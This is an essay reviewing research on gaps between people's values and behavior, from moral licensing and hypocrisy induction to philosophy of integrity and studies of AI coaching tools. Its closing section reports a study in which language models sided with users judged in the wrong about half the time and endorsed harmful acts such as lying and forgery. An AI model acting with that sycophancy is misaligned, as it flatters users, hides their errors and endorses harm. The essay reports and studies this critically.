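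The evidence for licensing is weaker than it once looked. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) found an average effect of d = 0.31 across 91 studies with 7,397 participants. But published studies had larger effects than unpublished ones, and some attempts to repeat well-known results failed. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes experiments with 105, 150 and 940 people, none of which confirmed an earlier finding that people donate less after writing about their own good qualities. A project across many laboratories did find licensing in a hiring task, but the effect was 0.15 instead of the original 0.87.

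*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) reanalyzed a later collection of studies using two methods of correcting for missing results. One reduced the average effect to 0.18 and the other to roughly zero.

Earlier reviews had included only studies whose researchers predicted licensing, which left out many that could have shown the opposite. Ferguson and colleagues then included those studies too, for a total of 217 effects and 31,242 participants, and found an overall effect of 0.04, not reliably different from zero. Licensing appeared only in studies that measured bad behavior such as cheating (0.25), not in those that measured good behavior such as donating. In one kind of study, people who had agreed to a small request for help were more likely to agree to a bigger one later, an effect of 0.44 in the opposite direction from licensing.

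The most recent review, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), covered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and examined whether being watched affects licensing. People might behave worse after a good deed because it has convinced them that they are good, or because it has convinced someone else. In the second case, licensing should depend on an audience.

| Review and type of study | Effect before correction | After correction for publication bias |
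|---|---|---|
| Kuper and Bott, all studies | 0.27 | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Ferguson and colleagues, bad behavior afterwards | 0.25 | −0.04 or 0.00 |
| *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, nobody watching | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Same review, others present but not watching closely | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Same review, somebody explicitly watching | 0.65 | 0.51 |

(Two figures in the last column come from two methods of correction.)

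Only the effect with an explicit audience clearly remains after correction. It is based on just 11 comparisons with 546 people, and the interval around the corrected figure runs from 0 to 0.79. Ferguson and colleagues warn against treating corrected figures as the true effects, and recommend concluding only that the true effects are smaller than the uncorrected ones.

The risk from good news therefore seems small when a person reads it alone. Someone who sees privately on a tracker that she reached her target probably won't behave worse afterward. She might if an app shares her success with friends, since she then has a reputation to rely on. But accurate feedback can still reduce effort without licensing, as control theory predicts for people who have beaten their goal.

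Lower guilt may also be an early sign of licensing. *Not All Green Behaviors Are Equal*, a study of 514 people, found that drawing attention to acts such as recycling reduced guilt about later unsustainable acts, but drawing attention to a vegetarian diet did not. Lower guilt does not show that people behaved worse, however, and the study was not a fully randomized experiment.

### Who points out the gap, and how

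People may resist a message because of how it reaches them. Before the hypocrisy experiment on showers, Elliot Aronson and Michael O'Leary tried signs in a university shower room. They reported in 1983 that only 6% of people complied with a wall sign asking them to turn off the water while soaping. A large sign on a tripod raised this to 19%, but it annoyed some people so much that they knocked it over or took very long showers. Psychologists call this reactance, an urge to reassert a freedom that seems threatened.

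The obtrusive sign still tripled the number of people who turned off the water, so a few angry reactions don't mean a message failed overall. But silently setting an example worked much better. When one student working for the researchers turned off the water, 49% of others did too, and when two did, 67% followed.

*Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025) tested how 706 Americans reacted to social media posts about politicians who harmed the environment, for example by using private jets. In some posts, the politician had also preached green principles. Readers rated these politicians' actions as less acceptable (2.83 against 3.49) and felt more anger, frustration and worry. But the accusation of hypocrisy made no difference to how they divided $100 among three charities, one of them environmental.

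The experiment measured onlookers' reactions, so it doesn't show how the accused would respond, but it does suggest why they might dismiss the charge. Hypocrisy bothered onlookers less if they supported climate policies, and also if the politician was on their own side. The loudest accusers may therefore be people who never shared the value, and the accused can reasonably doubt that these critics want environmentalists to be more consistent.

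A private message can be blunt and still work. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Energy Conservation*, all the households had answered questions about their attitudes to saving energy. Three groups then received tips on saving energy, and a control group got a thank-you letter. One of the three groups also learned that their heavy use of electricity was inconsistent with the attitudes they had expressed, another learned only that they were heavy users, and the third got just the tips. Over the next two weeks, the households told about the inconsistency saved more electricity than any other group. In the following two weeks, they still did better than the control group but no longer clearly better than the other two groups.

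This is one of the cleanest tests of whether seeing a gap helps. Everyone had answered the questions, so being asked can't explain the result. The second group got the same tips and also knew it used a lot of electricity, so that information can't explain it either. The remaining explanation is that people were told they were not living up to their own attitudes, and the extra benefit of telling them seems to have lasted about two weeks.

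The households read this message at home, where nobody else could hold it against them. Jeff Stone told Medical Xpress (2008) that reminders of hypocrisy should be private and not humiliating. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Hypocrisy Trap*, the behavioral scientist Michael Hallsworth similarly contrasts public accusations with gently showing people how their behavior contradicts what they have said. Fried's experiments support this advice, though no experiment described here tested whether the same message changes behavior more in private than in public.

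### Letting people find the gap themselves

Motivational interviewing avoids much of the problem of blame by having the person describe the gap. William Miller developed this counseling style in the early 1980s for people with drinking problems, and later refined it with Stephen Rollnick. The counselor asks open questions, listens, and repeats back what the client says about their goals and their drinking. Ideally, the client is the one who says, "I want to be around for my kids, and I'm drunk most evenings." Miller and Rollnick call this "developing discrepancy." If the counselor says it first, that invites the client to argue against it, and the client may be persuaded by their own arguments.

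Miller and two colleagues tested this idea in 1993 with 42 problem drinkers. All of them received a check-up and feedback on their drinking, some after a waiting period. Counselors delivered the feedback in either a confrontational or a client-centered style. Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks, and the reduction lasted for a year. The two styles did not differ reliably in their overall effect, which is some evidence that the feedback itself helped. But confrontation made clients more resistant, and the more a counselor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65).

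That correlation is strong, but counselors probably argue more with clients who are already resisting, which may explain part of it. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two styles.

In 2010, Brad Lundahl and colleagues combined 119 studies of motivational interviewing. Compared with no treatment or a weak alternative such as a leaflet, it had an average effect of g = 0.28. Compared with other specific treatments, the difference was 0.09 and not statistically significant. So motivational interviewing helps somewhat, about as much as other specific treatments, and often in less time. It is less certain that the method works by getting clients to voice the gap between their values and their behavior. Clients who spend more of the session arguing for change tend to do better afterwards, but they may have been readier to change from the start.

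Self-affirmation exercises are meant to make people feel secure before they hear something unwelcome. Typically, a person spends a few minutes writing about a value that matters to them but is unrelated to the coming message. A smoker might write about friendship before reading about lung disease. According to the underlying theory, which Claude Steele proposed in 1988, people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, so a reminder of their strengths in one area makes a failing in another less threatening.

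A 2015 meta-analysis of health studies by Tracy Epton and colleagues found that self-affirmation made people slightly more willing to accept threatening messages (d = 0.17) and slightly strengthened their intentions (d = 0.14). It changed behavior more (d = 0.32), though intentions usually change more than behavior. Self-affirmation may help people follow through on intentions they already have. But the 46 tests of behavior had only about 59 people each, so studies missing from the analysis may also have inflated the average effect.

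The theory also predicts that self-affirmation can remove the motive to change. If a man feels uneasy about a gap, reminding him that he is a loyal friend may relieve the unease without closing the gap, just as donating did for Stone's students. *Vicarious hypocrisy*, by Focella, Stone and colleagues, reports a similar effect in groups. People who saw a member of their own group behave hypocritically about sunscreen became more favorable to sunscreen themselves, but less so when the researchers had affirmed the group's identity.

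Timing may therefore matter, and so may what people can do next. The father could spend five minutes on Sunday writing about a friendship he is proud of, then look at his 26 orders and plan Monday's dinner. He might take the number more calmly than if he had seen it without warning. If he saw the number first and then received a message about what a good friend he is, he might feel better and still order a curry.

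## Is acting more consistently the same as acting better?

A smaller gap between values and behavior counts as success in most of the methods described so far. A moral argument for this could rest on either of two premises. One is that people's considered values are usually better than their lapses, so behavior improves as it moves closer to those values. The other is that integrity, or living by one's own standards, is good in itself. Each premise has some truth but doesn't hold in every case.

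The first premise is plausible for ordinary lapses. People tend to settle on their values when they are calm and act against them when they are tired, tempted or scared. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) argues in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* that principles are useful even to someone who trusts feelings more than rules, because principles can preserve a person's best feelings and guide that person when they feel mean, depressed or angry. But people also absorb values from those around them without much thought, so someone who grows up in an unjust society may absorb unjust ones.

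### Huckleberry Finn's lapse

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn is a white boy who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up in Missouri before the Civil War, and he believes helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner, who never did Huck any harm. As they get close to a free state, he feels so guilty that he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. On the way he meets two slave hunters, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth, finds he can't, and says the man is white. Afterward he despises himself for being weak.

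Huck has a large gap between his values and his behavior. Hypocrisy induction would have had him speak up for property rights and recall all the days he had spent helping Jim, and he would have felt even guiltier. If the procedure had worked as intended, he would have turned Jim in, and Jim would have been sent back into slavery.

In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller argues that a Huck who did overcome his reluctance and handed Jim over would deserve blame, even though he did what he thought was right. Another of the paper's examples is a young admirer of Ayn Rand who praises selfishness but is generous by habit. One day she notices the mismatch, summons her willpower and scornfully refuses to volunteer for a local charity. An app that pointed out the mismatch could have the same effect on her.

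Philosophers disagree about how much credit the original Huck deserves. Bennett thinks sympathy simply overpowers Huck's morality. Every reason Huck can think of favors turning Jim in, and he has only a sick feeling against it. Arpaly gives him more credit in *Moral Worth*. She thinks living alongside Jim has shown Huck that Jim is a person like himself, and that this is largely why Huck can't betray him, even though he has never put it into words. In her view, people deserve praise when they act for the reasons that make an act right, even if they don't recognize them as moral reasons. Sliwa (2016) disagrees and holds that an act has moral worth only if the person knows it is right.

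Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia, and Arpaly calls cases like Huck's, in which the judgment is wrong and the act is right, "inverse akrasia". In a passage quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she also argues that following one's best judgment is sometimes seriously irrational when acting against it would be only trivially so. For example, a man who has decided because of a bad dream never to speak to his brother again does better to answer the phone when his brother calls.

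Huck's instincts are not clearly a better guide than his principles. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points out that Huck feels sorry for the stranger who owns Jim's children, but not for the children. Later in the novel, he helps his friend Tom Sawyer keep Jim locked in a cabin for three weeks as a game. The boys fill the cabin with rats and hide a piece of a candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Clarke argues that a slave-owning society shaped Huck's sympathies as well as his principles, and that people need to think consciously about morality to overcome assumptions like his. Still, Clarke accepts that acting against one's judgment can sometimes deserve praise.

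A novel can't show how often people's lapses are better than their values. Lapses such as long showers and skipped workouts are rarely motivated by compassion, so the first premise may hold for most of the behavior in these experiments. But anyone who wants to close a gap should first ask whether the value is a good one.

### Living up to bad values, or to lower ones

People who live up to terrible values are a problem for the second premise. Bennett's example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told SS generals that it was hard to carry out mass murder and remain decent, and he praised them for having done both. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a deep inner division. But he still did what he believed to be his duty, and he might have killed fewer people if he had been weaker-willed.

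One could argue that integrity is always good, even in Himmler, whose crimes vastly outweighed it. This implies that he was better in one respect than an SS officer who shared his beliefs but let prisoners escape, which is hard to accept. Some philosophers avoid this result by saying that nobody with monstrous values can have integrity. But then integrity requires decent values as well as consistency, and closing the gap between values and behavior provides only consistency. The value of integrity seems to depend on a person's aims, as does the value of courage, which makes a bank robber more dangerous.

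People can also become consistent by lowering their standards. After lying to the slave hunters, Huck decides doing right is too much trouble and that from now on he will do whatever is handiest. His gap disappears because he no longer has a standard to fall short of. Bennett thinks Huck should have revised his morality instead of giving it up, since he now has no principles to restrain him when his sympathies fail. Huck's later treatment of Jim suggests Bennett is right about this danger. In Carrie Fried's experiments, the people who came to view recycling less favorably also became more consistent, but their behavior did not measurably improve.

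Still, it can be right to lower a standard that asks too much. One test is whether people lower it for everyone. If the father decides takeaway is fine for his own family but still looks down on his neighbors for ordering it, he is probably making an excuse.

### What is wrong with hypocrisy?

If inconsistency is sometimes harmless or even good, something else must explain why people dislike hypocrites so much. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan et al., 2017) argues that hypocrites send a false signal, because condemning a behavior implies that you avoid it. In the paper's experiments, condemning a behavior was more convincing than directly claiming to behave well, and people judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied directly about their own morals. Participants thought worse of a woman who downloaded music illegally if she had condemned the practice, but not if she had admitted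 while condemning it that she did it herself.

On another account, hypocrisy is wrong because it involves blaming others unfairly. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller imagine that Jeff and Kate both cheat on a law school entrance exam, and that Jeff then reproaches Kate for it. He is ready to blame her but not himself, without good reason for the difference. Fritz and Miller argue that he thereby rejects the moral equality of persons, and so loses the right to blame others, because that right is based on moral equality. If he sincerely blamed himself too, the charge of hypocrisy would be much weaker.

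*The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* objects that some people blame themselves and are still hypocrites. In its example, a preacher who campaigned against same-sex marriage while secretly having sex with men would still seem hypocritical even if he privately felt intense guilt. The paper suggests that hypocrites profess a commitment, fail to live up to it, and are unwilling to accept blame from others for failing. On this view, private guilt does not clear someone who hides his failure from the people he preaches to.

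People may also resent hypocrites for enjoying moral credit they haven't earned. O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020), in *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, tested this idea in seven experiments with 3,468 participants, using cases in which nobody sends a false signal. For example, a man sells tobacco openly and gives money to charity in secret. Participants thought him more hypocritical if he gave to an anti-smoking cause than to an anti-obesity cause. They inferred that he was trying to ease his conscience about his work, and considered this hypocritical when it succeeded. These results show what people call hypocrisy, not necessarily what is wrong, since an anti-smoking charity can do as much good with his money as with anyone else's.

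Someone who sincerely falls short can avoid all these charges. The father does nothing deceptive or unfair by ordering takeaway 26 times in a month while believing in home cooking. He would deceive people if he lectured other parents about fresh vegetables and kept quiet about the orders. He would be unfair if he blamed them and not himself. And he would be taking unearned credit if he felt like a better parent just for having the belief. In *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, Isserow and Klein (2017) likewise say that a mismatch between words and actions isn't enough to make someone a hypocrite, since most people sometimes change their minds or give in to temptation. In their view, hypocrites are people whose inconsistency undermines their claim to moral authority over others.

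Hypocrisy induction may create some of the hypocrisy it makes people feel. A swimmer who favors saving water and takes long showers has a gap between her values and her behavior, but she isn't misleading anyone. When the experimenter has her sign a flyer that ends "If I can do it, so can you!", she gives other people a false impression of herself. A meter that only showed her water use would not make her mislead anyone.

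### Keeping a standard one doesn't meet

People who fall short of a standard often do better to keep it than to drop it. Suppose one sister believes she should give 10% of her income to charity and gives 4%, while the other believes she owes strangers nothing and gives nothing. Only the second is fully consistent, but the first does more good. The first sister's belief also gives her a reason to give more next year, and a friend can remind her of it.

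Experiments on intentions give some evidence that aiming higher can improve what people do, even if it leaves them further from their goal. In Webb and Sheeran's review, programs that strengthened people's intentions changed their behavior about half as much as they changed their intentions. The experiments didn't test lowering intentions, so they can't show how much a person's behavior would worsen if they gave up a standard.

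This defense of aspiration depends on the person making an effort. *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* quotes the philosopher Macalester Bell on weak-willed hypocrites who feel remorse and try to improve, and suggests that many of them do little or nothing objectionable. A man who has said for twenty years that he will stop drinking, but has never gone a day without one, has a weaker claim to be aspiring. His ideal may even make things worse if it lets him see himself as someone about to stop.

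### When a gap is evidence against the value

A gap can be a reason to doubt that someone really holds a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* discusses a man who freely chooses one option although he supposedly judges another to be better, all things considered. He may not really think the other option is better, only that most people would think so. Similarly, the father may praise home cooking because he thinks parents are supposed to.

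A gap can also suggest that the value itself is mistaken. Isserow and Klein note that when people can't live up to their own moral standards, the standards may be too demanding. How much a failure counts against a standard depends on its cause. If the father didn't cook because he forgot to buy onions, that is no evidence against home cooking. If he ordered takeaway because he was tired and regretted it in the morning, that is weak evidence. But if he ordered it to have time to help his daughter with fractions, and would do the same again after thinking it over, he has a good reason to reconsider how often he needs to cook.

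In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a general method for resolving such conflicts, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person compares their general principles with their judgments about particular cases. When the two clash, they revise whichever they have less reason to trust, and they repeat this until all their principles and judgments fit together. Rawls counted only considered judgments, which exclude those people make when they are upset or stand to gain from the answer. So a lapse counts against a principle only if the person judges, on calm reflection, that they acted rightly.

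Huck would have had to turn his sick feeling into a judgment, such as that handing Jim over would be wrong, and then change his beliefs about property to fit. Bennett similarly says that people should check their principles against their sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. But Bennett thinks principles should sometimes win. He believes it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that people who took part would have been right not to let its horrors turn them into pacifists.

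Reflective equilibrium makes people's principles and judgments consistent with each other, but it doesn't make their behavior match. The father could conclude that he should cook three nights a week and still cook only once. The method can't guarantee good values either, because people may revise the wrong belief. Bennett also discusses the 18th-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who held that sinners deserve to suffer in hell forever. Pity for the damned might have led Edwards to question this. Instead, he argued that the saints in heaven will feel no pity and will rejoice at the sight of their suffering. His beliefs were appalling even though they fitted together well. Hearing other people's objections makes this kind of error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

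### How much of the evidence is about morality?

The experiments in the earlier sections measured outcomes of very different moral importance. Some mainly benefit the person who changes, some benefit society, and only a few concern how honestly or fairly people treat others.

| Kind of outcome | Behaviors studied | Some of the better evidence that showing people a gap helps |
|---|---|---|
| Prudential | Condom use, weight, exercise, screen time | Overweight adults lost more weight after value self-confrontation, and the loss lasted another year |
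| Socially useful | Water and energy use, recycling | Households told that their electricity use contradicted their attitudes saved more than others for about two weeks |
| Strictly moral | Honesty, fairness, discrimination | About a quarter of Rokeach's students responded to appeals from a civil rights group, compared with a tenth of the control group |

The categories overlap, since condoms also protect partners and saving electricity also lowers a household's bill. But there is clearly the least evidence on strictly moral behavior. Even Rokeach's result is about supporting a cause rather than treating people fairly.

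The largest experiments on honesty, which used the Ten Commandments and oaths, did not confront people with their own dishonesty. Batson's use of a mirror came closer to showing people a gap between their values and behavior, but his groups were small. The French students recalled their own discrimination, but the charts they saw could explain the results. The bullying study measured only intentions. The review by Ferguson and colleagues found that people were more generous after a misdeed but not reliably less likely to do wrong again.

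None of these experiments showed many people a record of their own dishonesty or unfairness and then observed whether they behaved better. Such an experiment would be hard to run because people usually try to hide their lies, which makes lying harder to record than metered water use.

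## What happens when an AI system points out the gap?

An AI system with access to a person's messages could record some of the conduct that researchers rarely see. Assistants with that kind of access went on wide sale in 2026. Parvez (2026) explains in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that OpenAI's Dot and Meta's Muse can access their users' emails, logins and calendar events. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened its agents to people on a cheaper subscription in December. These agents complete tasks on a user's computer, and with the same access they could compare what the user says with what the user does.

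Researchers have tested several parts of an AI system that would point out gaps between people's values and behavior. People often recognized themselves in what the AI inferred about them, and in one trial a conversation with a chatbot helped people make progress on their goals. But few of the studies measured behavior directly, and ordinary chatbots tend to side with the user instead of pointing out a gap.

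### How the system would find a gap

To point out a gap, an AI system has to find out what the person values, by asking or by inferring it. It also has to work out what the person did, using traces such as messages, calendars and screen activity. Then it has to decide which behavior bears on which value and phrase a response.

Each of these steps can go wrong. Suppose the father tells his assistant that cooking for his family matters to him. He may only be saying what he thinks parents should say. The assistant then finds 26 takeaway receipts in his email, but neither soup made from leftovers nor an evening spent on fractions produces a receipt. Some of the 26 orders may also have been office lunches rather than family dinners. Finally, the assistant could respond with an accusation that makes him defensive, or with praise that hides the problem.

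The missing evenings are the hardest of these errors to catch because the receipts don't show that anything is missing. A system that treats a partial record as complete can misjudge him even if every receipt is genuine.

Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, tested how well a language model describes people from such a record. Their program, ASPECT, profiles how someone communicates at work rather than what they value, but it also has to judge a person from the records they leave. Twenty employees of one organization gave it 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chats. For each trait, such as talkativeness, the model picked out examples and then rated the employee from 1 to 5 on statements like "I like to talk a lot." The employees rated themselves on the same 92 statements.

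The two sets of ratings matched exactly 24% of the time and differed by 1.39 points on average. Two sets of random ratings would have matched 20% of the time and differed by 1.6 points. ASPECT was better at identifying which of six broad traits were strong or weak in a given person, with an average correlation of 0.72. But it rated people as more precise than they rated themselves, by 1.69 points on average, probably in part because people tidy up their work messages before sending.

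The employees could often say what the record had missed. One pointed out that colleagues chat for five minutes before anyone starts recording, and that what looked like worry was risk management, part of the job. Another, who had hosted meetings, found that ASPECT had attributed other people's remarks to the host. ASPECT also gave a low rating when it found no examples of a trait. That makes sense for angry outbursts, which would probably show up in three months of messages, but not for thinking carefully before speaking, which messages don't show.

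Self-ratings can be wrong too, so the employees reviewed the profile alongside the evidence. In 411 evaluations, they agreed with ASPECT 141 times, kept their own rating 142 times, adopted ASPECT's rating 31 times and settled on something in between 42 times. The other 55 evaluations ended without a clear decision. (Elsewhere, the paper reports 99 compromises, but its own counts don't support that.) When the employees disagreed with ASPECT and reached a decision, they moved toward its rating about a third of the time. After reading the examples, one employee conceded that they made colleagues laugh more often than they had thought. Such changes could reflect better self-knowledge or deference to a confident-sounding AI system, and the study had no independent measure to distinguish the two.

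### Life goals from three hours of screen time

Inferring what people are trying to achieve is harder than inferring how they talk. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) built a program called Tempo to do this. Each person first answered 12 questions about their roles, routines and priorities. Tempo then took screenshots of their laptop for a week and grouped the recorded activity into increasingly broad descriptions, from single clicks to long-term life goals.

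Fourteen people then rated the goals Tempo had inferred. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating for accuracy was 1.25, and 80% of the goals got at least a 1. One participant was amazed that Tempo had identified their sense of purpose. But a simpler version, without the answers to the 12 questions or the layers of description, produced goals that were accurate about as often (79%). The answers helped more with whether a goal reflected the person's priorities. Participants rated 87% of the goals positively on this measure with the answers, and 73% without them. People's answers about their lives seem to have been a better guide to what mattered to them than the screenshots were.

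The answers also caused mistakes, because Tempo sometimes gave them too much weight and inferred a grand purpose from mundane activity. One participant had to point out that they were not changing careers to become a software engineer. Tempo also overemphasized work. The researchers estimate that 500 screenshots cover about an hour of active use, so the median of 1,498 amounts to roughly three hours in a week. Such a program would overstate the importance of work to a mother who answers email on her laptop and spends every evening with her children, because it would record only the email.

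Tempo's developers also built a prototype coach, with a style borrowed from motivational interviewing, that looks for goals getting less of a person's time. Before a deadline, the paper's first author received the message "The parts of your life that ground you are being squeezed into the margins," followed by a suggestion to call home for 15 minutes before ordering late-night food. The message comes very close to pointing out a value-behavior gap, but a demonstration on one of the program's own developers can't show whether such messages change what people do.

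### Curiosity, or a new excuse?

A system can also present a mismatch as something to explain rather than as a failure. Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Designing KRIYA*, interviewed 18 college students while they tried an AI companion for step and sleep data. KRIYA has users choose a "comfort zone," a range that seems realistic for the day, instead of a single target. In the evening, it shows how far the result was from that range and suggests possible reasons, such as a stressful afternoon at a desk.

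Several students said this made them curious and felt less judgmental than their usual health apps. But a mismatch without an explanation could be confusing, and some of KRIYA's explanations seemed too general. The students were also looking at invented data, so they didn't face the discomfort of seeing their own bad week.

One student said KRIYA had helped them see that it was okay to miss a goal for a couple of days. That could be a healthier attitude or an excuse. A program that supplies reasons for every shortfall might remove the motive to improve, as justifying lapses seemed to do in the experiments described earlier. The interviews can't settle this, because Zhu and colleagues did not measure anyone's behavior.

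### A chatbot that induces hypocrisy

In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot called Emily carry out hypocrisy induction. After an online meeting, the chatbot collected feedback from each participant. Before the next meeting, it passed the feedback on anonymously, helped each person set a goal, such as letting others speak more, and asked about a time when they had not met that goal.

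In the laboratory, 28 people in seven groups held one meeting without this conversation and then another with it. Afterward, they said Emily had influenced how they took part, and they rated the second meeting higher on four of five measures of quality. According to the paper's abstract, speaking time also became more balanced. The change was in that direction, but neither test was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.15).

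The ratings are also weak evidence, because the meeting with the full conversation always came second. People may have worked together better after 25 minutes of practice, although the researchers gave them a different task each time and recruited people who already knew one another. With only seven groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in who spoke. A larger experiment that varied the order would be worthwhile.

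A trial with ten people at a small consulting firm found no significant improvement in the quality of meetings. The consultants were busy and often hurried through the conversation. Only four gave feedback for colleagues, and only one offered a substantive criticism. Some still found the conversation useful for thinking about themselves. One realized they had been expecting too much of a less experienced colleague for months and decided to go back to basics at the next meeting.

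Emily influenced the user's choice of value. Houtti and colleagues programmed it to suggest that everyone should be able to take part, whether or not a colleague had raised this. When one consultant said their goal was to get things done, Emily steered them toward balanced participation. The consultant accepted the suggestion and reported being more mindful of participation in the meeting. Rokeach's experimenters had similarly chosen the value for their students.

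### The goal-setting trial

The strongest evidence here that talking to an AI system can change what people do is a randomized trial. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked 517 employed adults, mostly in Britain and the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month. They published their main hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

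One group typed in their goals without help. A second group first answered five written questions about their career, what gave them energy, their priorities and their constraints, and checked whether they wanted each goal or only felt they should pursue it. They had to spend at least 20 minutes on these questions. A third group discussed similar topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon," a career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a seven-point scale.

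| How people set their goals | People analyzed | Average progress (1 to 7) | Effect compared with typing alone (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed them in | 105 | 3.02 | – |
| Written questionnaire | 111 | 3.34 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Conversation with Leon | 107 | 3.45 | 0.33 |

An effect of 0.33 means that the average person who talked to Leon reported more progress than about 63% of those who only typed in their goals. This effect is close to that of self-monitoring programs in the larger studies that Harkin and colleagues reviewed.

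The chatbot outperformed the questionnaire by only 0.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.35, so the chatbot could have been somewhat better than the questionnaire or slightly worse. A trial would need around 2,450 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. If the averages in the table are right, the questionnaire produced about three quarters of the chatbot's improvement without any AI.

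However, the questionnaire may look better than it was. Fifty-three people assigned to it dropped out during the first session, far more than in the other two groups combined, probably because of the 20-minute minimum. Those who stayed may have been unusually determined. The final analysis included only 323 of the original 517 people.

Schimpf and colleagues think the chatbot added a sense of accountability. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to Leon agreed 0.51 points more strongly than the questionnaire group that the system would hold them accountable for their goals. Among people in these two groups, each extra point of felt accountability went with 0.29 points more progress. The chatbot may therefore have increased progress by 0.15 points (0.51 × 0.29; 95% interval 0.04 to 0.31) by making people feel accountable.

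This explanation fits the finding by Harkin and colleagues that monitoring works better when people report their results to somebody, and it suggests that a machine could fill that role. But the trial randomly assigned people to use the chatbot, not to feel accountable. Accountability and progress may be linked because conscientious people both feel more accountable and make more progress. The evidence was also weaker in the comparison where the explanation should have been easiest to confirm. Leon raised felt accountability most relative to the group that only typed in goals, yet accountability did not significantly explain the difference in progress between those two groups.

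Self-reports make the problem worse. Participants rated their own progress in the same app that had made some of them feel accountable, which gave those participants a reason to report good progress. Feeling accountable might therefore have raised their ratings without making them do more work. A record of finished applications or completed courses would have been more convincing.

The conversation also had no measurable effect on how closely people's goals matched their values. Schimpf and colleagues measured whether people pursued each goal out of interest and conviction or because of pressure and guilt. Neither Leon nor the questionnaire changed these reasons. Leon did help people set more specific goals, but it also let them stray from the topic. About 40% of the goals in the Leon group had nothing to do with careers, compared with 13% among people who only typed in their goals and 11%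 in the questionnaire group. Progress on a goal like running twice a week may not be comparable with progress toward a promotion.

Leon was designed to help people set goals, not to point out when they had failed to meet them, so the trial is better evidence for using a chatbot as a coach than as a critic. It suggests that the father might benefit from planning Monday's dinner with an assistant that will ask about it on Tuesday, though a sheet of good questions might help nearly as much.

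### Reviewers who meant to revise

Another study looked at feedback on work people had already done. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, tried an AI tool on the reviewers for its 2025 meeting. After a reviewer submitted a review, the tool flagged vague criticism, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, and suggested changes. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

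Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of these reviewers. They report that 78.4% intended to revise their reviews and 56.9% did. If everyone who revised had intended to, about 28% of those who intended to revise didn't follow through, compared with the 46% that Jekauc and colleagues report for physical activity.

But the survey asked reviewers whether they had *considered* revising, which is weaker than intending to. One reviewer who made no changes suggested laziness as the reason, but others had decided that the suggestions were redundant or useless, which is not a failure to follow through. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because they saw less need to or were less willing to change.

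The survey relied on reviewers' own accounts and had no control group. Chen and colleagues also cite the conference team's randomized trial of more than 20,000 reviews, in which reviewers revised only about a quarter of the reviews. The people who answered the survey had probably taken the feedback more seriously than most reviewers.

| System | People | Measure of conduct | Measures of reflection or satisfaction |
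|---|---|---|---|
| ASPECT | 20 | None | Agreement with the profile |
| Tempo | 14 | None | Ratings of the inferred goals |
| KRIYA | 18 | None | Interviews and ratings of the prototype |
| Emily, in the laboratory | 28 | Speaking time, with no significant change | Ratings of the meeting and of Emily's influence |
| Leon | 323 | Progress on goals, self-reported | Felt accountability and satisfaction |
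| Reviewer feedback survey | 51 | Revisions, self-reported | Ratings of the feedback |

None of these studies tested moral conduct over months. Houtti and colleagues' study of Emily came closest to testing moral conduct, since letting colleagues speak is a way of treating them fairly, but it measured behavior only in the next meeting. Schimpf and colleagues followed up after two weeks, and most of the goals they tracked concerned people's own careers.

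### Chatbots that take the user's side

The developers of these systems wanted users to reflect. An ordinary chatbot may instead assure a user who describes a quarrel that they have nothing to regret. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models for sycophancy. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the forum had decided that the person was. The models sided with that person 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including lying and forging a signature.

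According to Stanford's summary (2026), the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did across the Reddit posts and more general requests for advice. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which were among those tested, so today's rates may differ.

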